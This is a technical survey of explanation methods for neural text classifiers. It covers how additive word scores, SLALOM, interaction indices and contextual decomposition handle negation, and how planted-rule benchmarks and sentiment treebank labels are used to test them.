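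A transformer processes a text in layers, and in each layer, units called attention heads pass information between tokens. A head computes a value vector for every token, which is the information the token passes on. It also scores how relevant each token is to the receiving token. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one, so the receiving token gets a weighted average of the value vectors. A feed-forward network transforms this average together with the receiving token's own vector. After the last layer, the classifier computes its answer from a single token, the first in BERT and the last in GPT-2.

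Now suppose the text is "perfect", then "perfect perfect", and so on up to k copies.

1. All copies have the same embedding, so they have the same value vector v and the same raw score.
2. Each copy therefore gets a weight of 1/k.
3. The average is k × (1/k) × v = v, whatever k is.
4. The receiving token is also "perfect", so the feed-forward network gets the same input for every k, and the output never changes.

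An additive model with constant b and weight w for "perfect" would output b + w, then b + 2w, then b + 3w. The two can agree only if w is zero.

Leemann and colleagues state this as a proposition about texts of up to C tokens, where C is at least 2. If any token has a non-zero weight in second position or later, no setting of a transformer's parameters makes its output equal b + Σ wᵢ(tᵢ) for every such text. A token's weight may depend on its position i, so the result covers more than simple linear models. The only additive functions not ruled out are constants and those that depend only on the first token. Adding heads or layers doesn't help, because each head computes the same kind of average and each layer passes identical vectors to the next.

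### Texts of fixed length

The proof assumes that the transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that normally encode each token's position. It also requires a single additive rule to hold for texts of every length. Work on counting relies on the same property of averages. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) shows that a transformer cannot distinguish "10" from "1100" if it has no positional information and its attention is not restricted to earlier tokens, because the ratio of digits is the same in both. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) adds that this limitation no longer holds once a positional embedding marks the last position.

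The proposition doesn't apply when words are masked with a placeholder, because the length stays fixed. An additive transformer is then easy to construct. If all n tokens get equal attention and each value vector carries its token's weight w, with w = 0 for the placeholder, the head computes (1/n) Σ w(tᵢ), and a final layer multiplies this by the constant n. Word scores also have to fit only the maskings of one text, while the proposition concerns a single rule for all texts. So the proposition doesn't prove that additive scores must describe a transformer badly on a particular review.

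Keeping the text the same length still doesn't separate a word's direction from its weight. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives the scores LIME produces for a one-layer attention model when LIME replaces words with an "unknown" token. A word's score is near zero whenever its attention weight times its value is close to the same product for the placeholder, so a neutral word and an ignored one can get similar scores.

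Real models can detect a text's length even when it varies. BERT places a special marker at the start of every text, and the proof treats this marker as an ordinary token. If the marker has the same raw score as each of k copies of "perfect", its weight is 1/(k + 1), which falls as the text grows. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes a trained model in which the weight on such a marker is a proxy for a count.

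In reply to the objection about positional embeddings, Leemann and colleagues argue that the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax separately for every possible text, and that the number of texts grows exponentially with length. This seems too pessimistic, since the network would only have to multiply the average by the length. Yehudai and colleagues prove that recovering a count from its inverse takes a feed-forward layer whose width grows in proportion to the largest count. Their construction uses four units per count, so BERT's 3,072 hidden units would be enough for counts up to 768. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained transformers learn to add.

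### Additive data, averaging models

Leemann and colleagues trained models on artificial texts in which the sum of the word weights set the log odds of a positive label. Each text had about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten, with weights such as +1.5 for "perfect", −1.5 for "worst" and 0 for "movie". The researchers then tested the models on texts containing only the word "perfect", where each copy raises the true log odds by 1.5.

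A fully connected network, which has no attention, followed the rise fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 each gave almost the same output at every length, and adding layers made no difference. All three had their usual positional embeddings, so the effect doesn't depend on removing them.

A four-layer BERT gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and −2.5 for "worst worst". An additive model that matches these outputs must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in second position, so it predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". BERT's actual output was 0.0, close to the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

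These test texts were very different from the training texts, nearly all of which had between 10 and 20 words. In texts of that length, the average and the sum are almost proportional, so the models could do almost as well in training without learning the difference.

### A value and an importance for each word

The surrogate that Leemann and colleagues propose, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model or SLALOM, gives each word two scores. Its value v is its direction and strength, and its importance s determines how much it counts beside other words:

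F(t) = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

Adding the same amount to every s leaves the weights α unchanged, so the scale depends on a convention, such as making the importances sum to zero.

A word on its own has all the weight, so its value is the model's output for that word alone. In the example, v(pleasing) = +3 and v(routine) = −1. The output for the pair then determines the weights:

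α(pleasing) = (f(both) − f(routine)) / (f(pleasing) − f(routine)) = (−0.6 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.1

The other weight is 0.9, so the importance of "routine" is higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A reader can now see that "pleasing" is the stronger word but "routine" has more weight.

This took three runs of the classifier. If a model follows the formula exactly and isn't constant, 2m − 1 runs are enough to find the scores for m different words. That method is numerically unstable in practice, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores by minimising squared error on many altered texts. The faster version, SLALOM-eff, uses random pairs of words from the text, while SLALOM-fidel uses copies of the text with up to five random tokens deleted.

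For a display with one colour per word, they combine the scores into v × exp(s). In the example this is proportional to 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 for "pleasing" and 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 for "routine", which add up to the output. They present the product as the gradient of the output as a word fades out. But by their derivation the gradient is α(v − F), which is proportional to the product only if the output F is zero. For example, a neutral word with a value of 0 in an enthusiastic review gets a product of 0, but deleting it would raise the output because it dilutes the praise.

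### Tests of the two scores

SLALOM described the models trained on additive data better than an additive fit did in all twelve combinations of model and depth. On new texts similar to the training texts, the mean squared error for a two-layer BERT was 0.10 with SLALOM and 0.28 with the additive fit. For a two-layer GPT-2, the difference was small, with errors of 0.22 and 0.25. An error of 0.28 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.5 in log odds, while the word weights and frequencies imply a standard deviation of about 2.4 for the true log odds. If the models' outputs varied about as much, the additive fit still described them fairly well.

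The remaining tests used real film and restaurant reviews. One compared SLALOM's scores with those of Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that weights each word by how much more often it occurs in positive reviews than in negative ones. Averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, the rank correlation was 0.64 for SLALOM's values and 0.34 for its importances. This suggests the values capture direction. But Naive Bayes ignores context, and these values came from fits to two-word texts, so the agreement isn't evidence that SLALOM handles context well.

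Importances should be better than the absolute size of the values at identifying the words that people marked as relevant to a restaurant review. The measure was AU-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. The results were nearly the same, at 0.724 for importances and 0.716 for absolute size. With BLOOM, a transformer with 7.1 billion parameters, absolute size did better, at 0.739 against 0.712. This test therefore gives little support to the idea that the two scores play different roles.

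The strongest result comes from a test of numerical prediction, in which Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from a review and used each explanation to predict the change in output. SLALOM-fidel had up to 70 per cent lower squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. LIME, SHAP and the other additive methods had similar errors to one another. The test favours SLALOM-fidel because it learned from the same kind of deletions, and because averaging and adding differ most when the text is shortened. Deleting a few random tokens from a long review will also seldom separate "not" from the word it modifies.

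SLALOM had no such advantage on tests that use only the ranking of the words. Two explanations can rank words equally well even if only one predicts the size of the effects. In one test, the experimenter starts without the words and inserts the top-ranked ones first, and a lower score is better. The combined SLALOM scores and SHAP tied at 0.032 on film reviews. The main text calls this a deletion test, but the appendix identifies it as insertion. On the actual deletion test, where higher is better, SLALOM-fidel scored 0.866 and SHAP 0.868. On restaurant reviews, SHAP scored 0.854, SLALOM-eff 0.801 and SLALOM-fidel 0.687.

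Most of these models were small, with 31 to 124 million parameters. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) used a model with 322 million parameters that sorts short requests by intent. SLALOM's scores had a rank correlation of 0.840 with exact Shapley values, compared with 0.567 for leave-one-out. SLALOM therefore approximates Shapley values well here, but it also shares their problems with "not good".

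Brom and Weigang also replaced the model's final stage with one that adds up a contribution from each token. Accuracy fell by 28.7 percentage points in Portuguese and 31.8 in English. A version with a small non-additive remainder lost only about 4 points, so a nearly additive final stage need not reduce accuracy much. That version didn't yield exact word scores either, because the earlier layers had already mixed the words, and more than half of the evidence came from special tokens and separators.

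Researchers still use additive surrogates for larger models that generate text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) builds a linear surrogate from attention weights, and *RoPE-LIME* (2026) fits a weighted linear surrogate.

### Why an average cannot reverse a word

A weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers it averages. If v(not) = 0 and v(good) = +2, SLALOM's output for "not good" is 2 × α(good), which lies between 0 and +2 whatever the importances are, so it can never reach −2.

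One could make "not" strongly negative instead. With v(not) = −6 and equal importances, "not good" gets −2 as required, but "not" alone gets −6, while the classifier gives it 0. If v(bad) = −2, the output for "not bad" must also lie between −6 and −2, so it can't be positive. More generally, if "good" is positive and "bad" is negative, no choice of importances can make "not good" negative and "not bad" positive, because the first requires v(not) to be below zero and the second requires it to be above zero.

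Fitting each text separately removes the conflict between the two phrases, but SLALOM still can't fit "not good" by itself. The formula is undefined for an empty text, so three free numbers (the two words' values and the difference in their importance) must match three outputs. The closest fit in squared error approaches −1 for "not", +2 for "good" and −1 for the phrase. The additive function 4 − 4n − 2g, whose coefficients are the leave-one-out scores, matches all three outputs exactly, though it would assign +4 to the empty text.

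SLALOM cannot represent strengthening either. The table shows the earlier modifiers of "good" again, with SLALOM's values set to the outputs for single words.

| What the modifier does to "good" | Model's output for the phrase | Closest SLALOM output |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | +4 | +2 |
| Raises it by half, as in "very good" | +3 | +2 |
| Halves it | +1 | +1 |
| Cancels it | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses it, as in "not good" | −2 | 0 |

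SLALOM can only approach the outputs of +2 and 0, because every word keeps some weight. It describes weakening exactly but misses the strengthening in "very good", which an additive fit captured well. For the same reason, SLALOM can never score two words of praise together higher than the stronger one alone.

This limit applies to the surrogate but not to transformers, because their later layers average vectors that already combine "not" with "good". Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores individual tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

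Their case study shows how this affects the scores of negation words. In a BERT model trained on film reviews, "never", "without" and "doesn" (a piece of "doesn't") had high importance and strongly negative values, as did "somehow" and "maybe". The researchers made four small edits to a review, such as adding some of these words, and changed the model's prediction from positive to negative while barely changing the review's meaning, so the scores had revealed a real weakness in the model. But the scores came from random pairs of words, in which "never" seldom appears with the word it modifies. Its negative value therefore doesn't reliably show its effect in a phrase like "never fails to impress".

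## Experiments with a planted correct answer

Leemann and colleagues knew what their models should compute because they wrote the rule behind the artificial texts. Other researchers use the same idea to test scoring methods. They design a task with a known rule, train a model until it follows the rule, and check whether the scores point to the right words.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) argues that negation should appear as an interaction between "not" and the word it modifies, and that a network needs fixing if no such interaction is detectable. But the method may have missed an interaction that the network has learned. A planted rule can help distinguish a faulty network from a missed interaction, as long as the model follows the rule.

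An explanation is supposed to describe the model, not the rule behind the data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore define the correct answer as whatever influences the model's output, even if the model has learned something wrong. A fitted model can also contain interactions that the true rule lacks, so *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) tests each method first on the true function and then on models fitted to noisy data.

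A model that gets 90 per cent of the test texts right is not following the planted rule on the rest, and may not be following it on many of the others either. An odd-looking score could therefore describe the model correctly. Accuracy near 100 per cent excludes rules that fail on the test texts, but the model could still be using a different rule that gives the same answers on all of them.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *XAI-Units* by building networks by hand, so that each computes its rule exactly. They argue that planted answers are trustworthy only with such models. But results for hand-built networks may not hold for trained ones. For this reason, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained ordinary models on a mixture of real and altered texts.

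### Invented tokens in real reviews

Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews, film reviews about ten times longer, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented tokens that occur nowhere else, such as #0 and #1, inserted them into copies of existing texts, and set the labels by one of three rules:

- **Single token**: #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context**: the same, but only if another special token is also present.
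- **Ordered pair**: #0 and #1 both occur, and the first one sets the label.

These copies made each dataset 20 per cent larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also added a single special token to some ordinary texts and left their labels unchanged, which encouraged the models to check for both tokens.

They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. Every model got at least 99.7 per cent right on test texts that all contained a complete shortcut, while models trained without the altered texts got 50 per cent, so the special tokens determined the labels. However, a model that used only #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would also score this well, because the context token is in all of these test texts. The lone tokens in the training data discourage models from learning this rule, but neither check excludes it.

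The measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method puts at the top of its ranking (the top one for the single-token rule, the top two for the others). These are the results for the short film reviews, where random scores would get about 0.1 or less:

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
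| Size of gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | BERT | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The size of the gradient worked best for BERT but was one of the worst methods for the LSTM, where it typically found only one of the two tokens. Success on the simplest rule was also a poor predictor of success on the others. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the word's embedding, found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM on all three collections, but its precision for the token in context fell to 0.35 on the long reviews. These figures all come from one training run per model.

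A method can pass the single-token test by detecting one word. In the two-token rules, the tokens interact, since neither has its effect without the other, but a method can rank them perfectly without showing this. Suppose the pair adds 4 to the log odds and either token alone adds nothing. Each token then has a Shapley value of +2 and a leave-one-out score of +4, so both rank highest. The planted rules are easier than negation because neither token reverses the other's effect. In "not good", the Shapley value of "good" is 0, the same as for a filler word.

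Highlights can't fully express the ordered-pair rule, because a reader would see two coloured tokens but couldn't tell that their order mattered. Bastings and colleagues accept that scores of this kind show neither the model's logic nor the interactions between its inputs.

### Mosaics of whole sentences

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) plant sentences whose class is known, rather than a known rule. They take sentences that the model classifies correctly and join them in random order into a mosaic, half from a target class and half from other classes. They assume that evidence for the target class lies in its own sentences and evidence against it lies in the others. The TextFocus score is the share of total attribution, adjusted for sentence length, that fits this assumption. Attribution fits if it is positive in a target-class sentence or negative in any other.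 Random attributions would score about 0.5.

The tests used DistilBERT models for short film reviews, long film reviews and tweets expressing six emotions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.92, 0.83 and 0.94 on the three tasks, and LIME scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. Four other methods, including the plain gradient, were close to 0.5.

This result is compatible with the excellent one for gradients on BERT, because the two studies calculated different things. A gradient has one component for each dimension of the embedding. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the components because their test requires signed scores. Bastings and colleagues got their best results from the gradient's overall size, which has no sign. When they averaged the components for BERT, precision was only 0.34 to 0.46.

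The TextFocus score depends on which sentence receives the attribution and hardly at all on which words within it do. If "The film was not good" is a target sentence for "negative", a method could attribute everything to "film" and still get a perfect score. Most sentences also contain words that match their label, so a method that only recognised positive and negative words would score well without representing any interaction between them. The assumption can also fail, as Mariotti and colleagues note, because a favourable review may criticise parts of a film.

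### Scores for pairs of words

Several methods score pairs of words directly. Most of them start from the interaction defined earlier for "not good", measured while some set S of other words is also visible:

δᵢⱼ(S) = f(S with i and j) − f(S with i) − f(S with j) + f(S)

In a longer text, this can vary with S, so each method needs a way to combine the different values. For a text of d words, the Shapley interaction index is

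Σ s! (d − s − 2)! / (d − 1)! × δᵢⱼ(S)

where the sum runs over every set S of the remaining words and s is the number of words in it. The Shapley–Taylor index that Dhamdhere and colleagues propose uses different weights:

(2 / d) × Σ δᵢⱼ(S) / C(d − 1, s)

The Shapley–Taylor index also gives each single word its isolated effect, f(word) − f(nothing). All its scores add up to the difference between the full output and f(nothing), which the older index doesn't guarantee. The two indices agree on pairs unless three or more words interact. If three words jointly add an amount c, the Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair c/3, while the older index gives each pair c/2, so the three pairs total 1.5c.

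Integrated Hessians, from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, applies Integrated Gradients to its own scores, to find how much one feature contributes to the score of another:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

Integrated Hessians needs second derivatives. Many networks are made of straight pieces whose second derivative is zero, so Janizek and colleagues first smooth the corners where the pieces meet. Their clearest example is XOR, a function whose output is high when exactly one of two features is on. When both are on, Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of zero, just as it does when both are off. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two cases because it gives a negative interaction only when both are on.

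Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, first detects interactions and then scores groups. For each pair it calculates

½ × ( δᵢⱼ(all other words)² + δᵢⱼ(nothing)² )

It selects the strongest pairs and merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. A group's score is f(group) − f(nothing), its effect when everything else is masked.

The simplest pair score is group ablation, f(all words) − f(all words except i and j). It measures the pair's joint effect rather than their interaction, since two strong words also get a large score in an additive model, where words do not interact.

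With the same model outputs as before, the methods give quite different results for "not good" and "never fails to impress".

| Method | "not", "good" | "fails", "impress" | "never", "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | −4 | −1.33 | +2.67 |
| Integrated Hessians, both directions | −2 | −0.22 | +1.78 |
| Group ablation | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Archipelago | −2 | +2 for all three words | +2 for all three words |

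The Shapley interaction index gives the pair "fails" and "impress" a score of 0 because it averages their interaction without "never" (−4) and with it (+4). So pair scores can cancel out, just as word scores can. Archipelago squares both values before averaging, so it detects the interaction, but its single score for the phrase doesn't show that one word reversed the effect of another.

Tsang and colleagues tested the detection step on four functions of 40 features with known interactions, and it ranked every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair. On three of the functions, the competing methods they could run performed close to chance. However, the researchers had chosen functions whose interactions suit the two contexts the formula uses, one with all other features visible and one with none visible.

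### Three artificial languages

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, compared these methods on models that they had trained to separate valid strings from slightly corrupted ones. They used three artificial languages:

- **Identity rule**: the first two symbols are the same and the rest are random, as in "aabcb". There are three symbols, and corruption changes one of the first two.
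- **Dyck-2**: round and square brackets nest correctly, as in "([])". Corruption changes one bracket into any other.
- **Palindromes**: the second half mirrors the first, but in a separate set of symbols, as in "abBA".

The corpora contained 1,000, 15,000 and 5,000 strings respectively, none longer than 20 symbols. The networks had a single layer with 20 hidden units and reached 100 per cent accuracy on both training and test strings. The published scores are for LSTMs, but transformers gave similar results.

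To evaluate a method, Jumelet and Zuidema took each symbol with a known partner and ranked its interactions with all the other symbols. A score of 1 means the correct partner always came first, and a random ranking scores about 0.5. They also tried different replacements for a missing symbol, including a vector of zeros and symbols from other valid strings.

| Method | Identity: zeros | Identity: valid strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: valid strings | Palindromes: zeros | Palindromes: valid strings |
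|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

The squared second derivative at the input, which needs no replacement symbols, scored 0.93 on the identity rule but only 0.41 on brackets and 0.52 on palindromes.

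The choice of replacement often mattered more than the choice of method, and the identity rule shows why. If replacements come from valid strings and the three symbols are equally common, replacing one of the first two symbols leaves a valid string valid a third of the time. Replacing both always leaves it valid, because the new symbols are also identical. With an output of 1 for valid and 0 for invalid, the interaction between the first two symbols is therefore 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, while any pair that includes a later symbol has an interaction of zero.

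With the same replacements, the ordinary Shapley value is zero for each of the first two symbols, as it is for the irrelevant symbols after them. Here, scoring pairs of symbols recovers the rule, which scoring each symbol separately misses completely.

Group ablation also gets a perfect result with these replacements, although by its formula the correct pair has an effect of zero, the smallest for either symbol. The published ranking presumably reverses the sign. Unlike group ablation, Archipelago keeps the pair and replaces everything else. Keeping the pair changes nothing if the replacement string is already valid but repairs the string if it is corrupted, which may partly explain why Archipelago scores 0.24 with valid strings and 1.00 with corrupted ones.

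Archipelago and Integrated Hessians each get a perfect score on the identity rule with one type of replacement, but neither scores above 0.84 on the other two languages with any replacement. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that both methods consistently fail to find the correct interactions, which is slightly too strong given the perfect scores.

For brackets, the best replacement swapped each bracket for the other type, "(" for "[" and so on. Group ablation and the Shapley interaction index then scored 1.000, and the Shapley–Taylor index scored 0.999. A string stays valid when both members of a matching pair are swapped, but not when only one is. However, this replacement requires knowing how the language works, and Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it is unclear what the equivalent would be in a natural language. Both Shapley indices still scored about 0.99 with replacements that were likely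 given the visible symbols, which require less prior knowledge.

Jumelet and Zuidema also argue that a model with perfect accuracy must rely solely on the grammar, which isn't quite true for the bracket task. Changing one bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of at least one type, so a model could get every string right by counting, without tracking which bracket closes which. The near-perfect scores suggest that this network learned the pairs, since a model that only counted would treat every ")" as an equally good match for a given "(".

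### From grammars to English

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. This task has no planted answer, so they compared the interactions with a grammatical parse, in which each word except the root attaches to a parent word. They assumed that a word should interact strongly with its parent. To keep exact calculation feasible, they used sentences of at most 14 tokens and excluded any with words that the tokenizer splits.

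Group ablation with a padding token as the replacement scored highest, at 0.76. The two Shapley indices scored between 0.66 and 0.75, depending on the replacement, and Integrated Hessians did little better than chance. A vector of zeros was now the best replacement for both Shapley indices, although it had been a poor choice for the artificial languages, so the results on those languages were a poor guide to choosing a replacement here.

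Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem and leave its cause open. The methods may work less well on a larger model, or RoBERTa may rely less on grammatical relations than Jumelet and Zuidema assumed. RoBERTa's predictions of acceptability also had a correlation of only about 0.70 with the correct labels, so they don't establish which rules it follows.

The parse is a particularly doubtful reference for negation. In "The film was not good", the parser would normally attach both "not" and "good" to "was". A method that found a strong interaction between "not" and "good" would get no credit for it, and could even score lower.

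*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens et al., 2024) measured interactions between pairs of words in BERT and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Interactions were stronger between nearby words in both models. In BERT, they were also stronger between grammatically close words and within idioms such as "break a leg". We would expect these patterns in a good language model, but they are weaker evidence than a planted rule because nobody knows how strongly these words really interact inside the models. The measure is also always positive, so it could not show whether one word reverses another or strengthens it.

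### Planted reversals outside text

Benchmarks from 2025 or 2026 that plant a negation or an exception in text are hard to find. The closest ones use tables of numbers. Lee and colleagues include "cancellation" features that switch off the effect of another feature. They give the example of a system that predicts a patient's risk of death, where a normal temperature usually lowers the risk but means little if the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Their one text task inserts a trigger, and a method can pass it by spotting words.

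*How do features act in an individual prediction?* uses the rule 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃, which is closer to the "not good" example. The rule's first two terms have the same form as the earlier function 2g − 4ng, so when x₂ is high, increasing x₁ lowers the output instead of raising it. These data are also tabular.

The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues covers images, tables and time series. It defines a component's correct score as its leave-one-out score, so the Shapley values for "not good" would count as errors. The planted rule alone doesn't determine which kind of score is correct.

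The experiment by Bastings and colleagues could be adapted to negation by adding an invented token that reverses the label indicated by the next token, and testing models on texts with and without it. An explanation method that gave the reversed token a score of zero, as the Shapley value might, would fail on a known rule, and the score could not be defended by appealing to the model's hidden reasoning.

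A method that passed this test might still fail on real negation. The invented token would always reverse exactly one word, but "not" leaves "good" positive in "not only good but brilliant" and applies to two words in "not heartwarming or entertaining". A language model learns these uses from many different examples and may handle some well and others badly.

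## Tests on negated phrases with sentiment labels

Ordinary sentences have no planted rule, so researchers who test scores on real negations have mostly relied on human judgements. Many of these judgements come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) describe in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They built it from 11,855 sentences in film reviews. A parser divided each sentence into nested phrases, down to single words. Three people then rated each of the 215,154 different phrases on a slider with 25 positions, from very negative to very positive.

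When every phrase has a sentiment label, researchers can compare a phrase with its parts. For example, "not" and "very" are neutral, "good" is positive, "very good" is very positive, and "not very good" is negative.

The raters saw ten random phrases at a time, without the sentences they came from. The *Supplementary Material* by Socher, Perelygin and colleagues reproduces the instructions, which call the task "highly subjective". The average variance of the ratings was 9.7, which is a typical spread of about three slider positions. The labels therefore record how readers perceive a phrase in isolation, and no sentiment model was used to produce them.

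### Splitting a network's state in two

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, used the treebank to test contextual decomposition, a way of scoring phrases in an LSTM. As an LSTM reads, it keeps a vector h, its hidden state, that summarises the text so far. The classifier computes its answer from the last hidden state. Contextual decomposition takes one phrase and writes every hidden state as a sum

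h = β + γ

where β comes from the phrase alone and γ from everything that involves other words. The classifier's final layer turns the last β into the phrase's score.

Sums are easy to split this way, but an LSTM also multiplies vectors together. If each factor is a phrase part plus a remainder, the product has four terms. Only the product of the two phrase parts belongs to β, and the mixed terms go to γ. An LSTM also applies curved functions such as tanh. If y₁ comes from the phrase and y₂ from the rest of the text, the phrase's share of tanh(y₁ + y₂) is

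½ [tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

which is the Shapley value of y₁ in a game with two players.

The "not good" classifier outputs 2g − 4ng. The split should give "good" a score of +2, because only the 2g term involves "good" alone, and it should give "not" 0 and the whole phrase −2. Murdoch and colleagues define the negation interaction as the phrase's score minus the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates. Here that is −2 − 0 − 2 = −4, the same interaction as before.

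The first test compared each method's scores for single words with the coefficients of a linear classifier. On the treebank, the correlation was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and 0.51 for leave-one-out. On Yelp reviews of businesses, it was 0.52 for contextual decomposition and 0.56 for an older method for LSTMs. A linear classifier gives "good" the same coefficient in every sentence, so this comparison favours methods whose scores change little with context.

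Murdoch and colleagues' best-known example is the phrase "used to be my favorite", from a negative Yelp review. "Favorite" is a strongly positive word, with a linear coefficient in the 93rd percentile, but the four competing methods scored it as negative or neutral. Contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that contain a part with the opposite sentiment. The competing methods gave positive and negative parts nearly identical distributions of scores, while contextual decomposition clearly separated the two.

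A similar test used longer passages from the treebank, each a third to two thirds the length of its review and opposite in sentiment to the review as a whole. The measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, the gradient 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients gave 87 per cent of the positive passages a negative score.

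To test negation, Murdoch and colleagues collected short phrases from the treebank that begin with words such as "not", "never" or "lacks". Some are positive, such as "isn't a bad film", and others are negative, such as "isn't very interesting". The interactions from contextual decomposition clearly separated the two groups, and both lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. With leave-one-out, the groups overlapped noticeably around zero. For "not good", the same subtraction with leave-one-out scores gives −2 + 4 + 2 = +4. The sign is reversed because each word's score already includes the whole interaction, but this doesn't matter for separating two groups.

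Because the last β is a vector, one can also search for phrases with similar vectors. The nearest neighbours of the interaction in "not bad" included the interactions in "never dull" and "never fails". This suggests that the LSTM had learned something general about negating criticism, although Murdoch and colleagues present the result as anecdotal evidence.

### Averaging over other sentences

Contextual decomposition is supposed to isolate a phrase's own contribution, but Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that its scores still depend on the rest of the sentence. This is because its formula for curved functions uses both the phrase's contribution, y₁, and that of the rest of the sentence, y₂. When y₁ = 1, the phrase's share is 0.76 if y₂ = 0 but 0.40 if y₂ = 2. A later version, agglomerative contextual decomposition, changes this formula,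 but its scores still depend on context because of how it divides up the network's constant terms.

Jin and colleagues argue that a phrase needs a score of its own before anyone can say what combining it with another phrase adds. They define this score as the average effect of masking the phrase over all the sentences that contain it. Since most long phrases occur only once, they approximate the average by varying the sentence at hand:

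1. A small language model proposes new words for the positions around the phrase.
2. The classifier scores the altered sentence with the phrase present and again with the phrase masked.
3. The phrase's score is the average difference over 20 such alterations.

This method is called Sampling and Occlusion (SOC). Suppose the language model puts "not" before "good" in one sample out of ten and a neutral word in the others. The score of "good" is then 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = +1.6, whether the original review had "not good" or "so good". A second method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition (SCD), applies the same averaging to the nonlinear functions inside the network.

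The tests compared both methods with earlier ones on an LSTM and BERT. Neither classifier was trained on the treebank's phrase labels. The table shows how each method's scores correlate with a linear classifier's coefficients for words and with human ratings for phrases. GradSHAP is an additive method that combines Integrated Gradients with SHAP.

| Method | LSTM: words | LSTM: phrases | BERT: words | BERT: phrases |
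|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| GradSHAP | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Model's output for the phrase alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

SOC did best on BERT, where contextual decomposition, which was designed for LSTMs, did poorly. On the LSTM, the gains over simpler methods were small. Giving the model the phrase by itself worked about as well as SOC for phrases, and GradSHAP was close behind. GradSHAP, an additive method, nearly matched SCD on both models, although Jin and colleagues write that additive methods totally fail to explain how words combine. Most phrases in the treebank contain no negation, so a method can do well on these averages and still get every negated phrase wrong.

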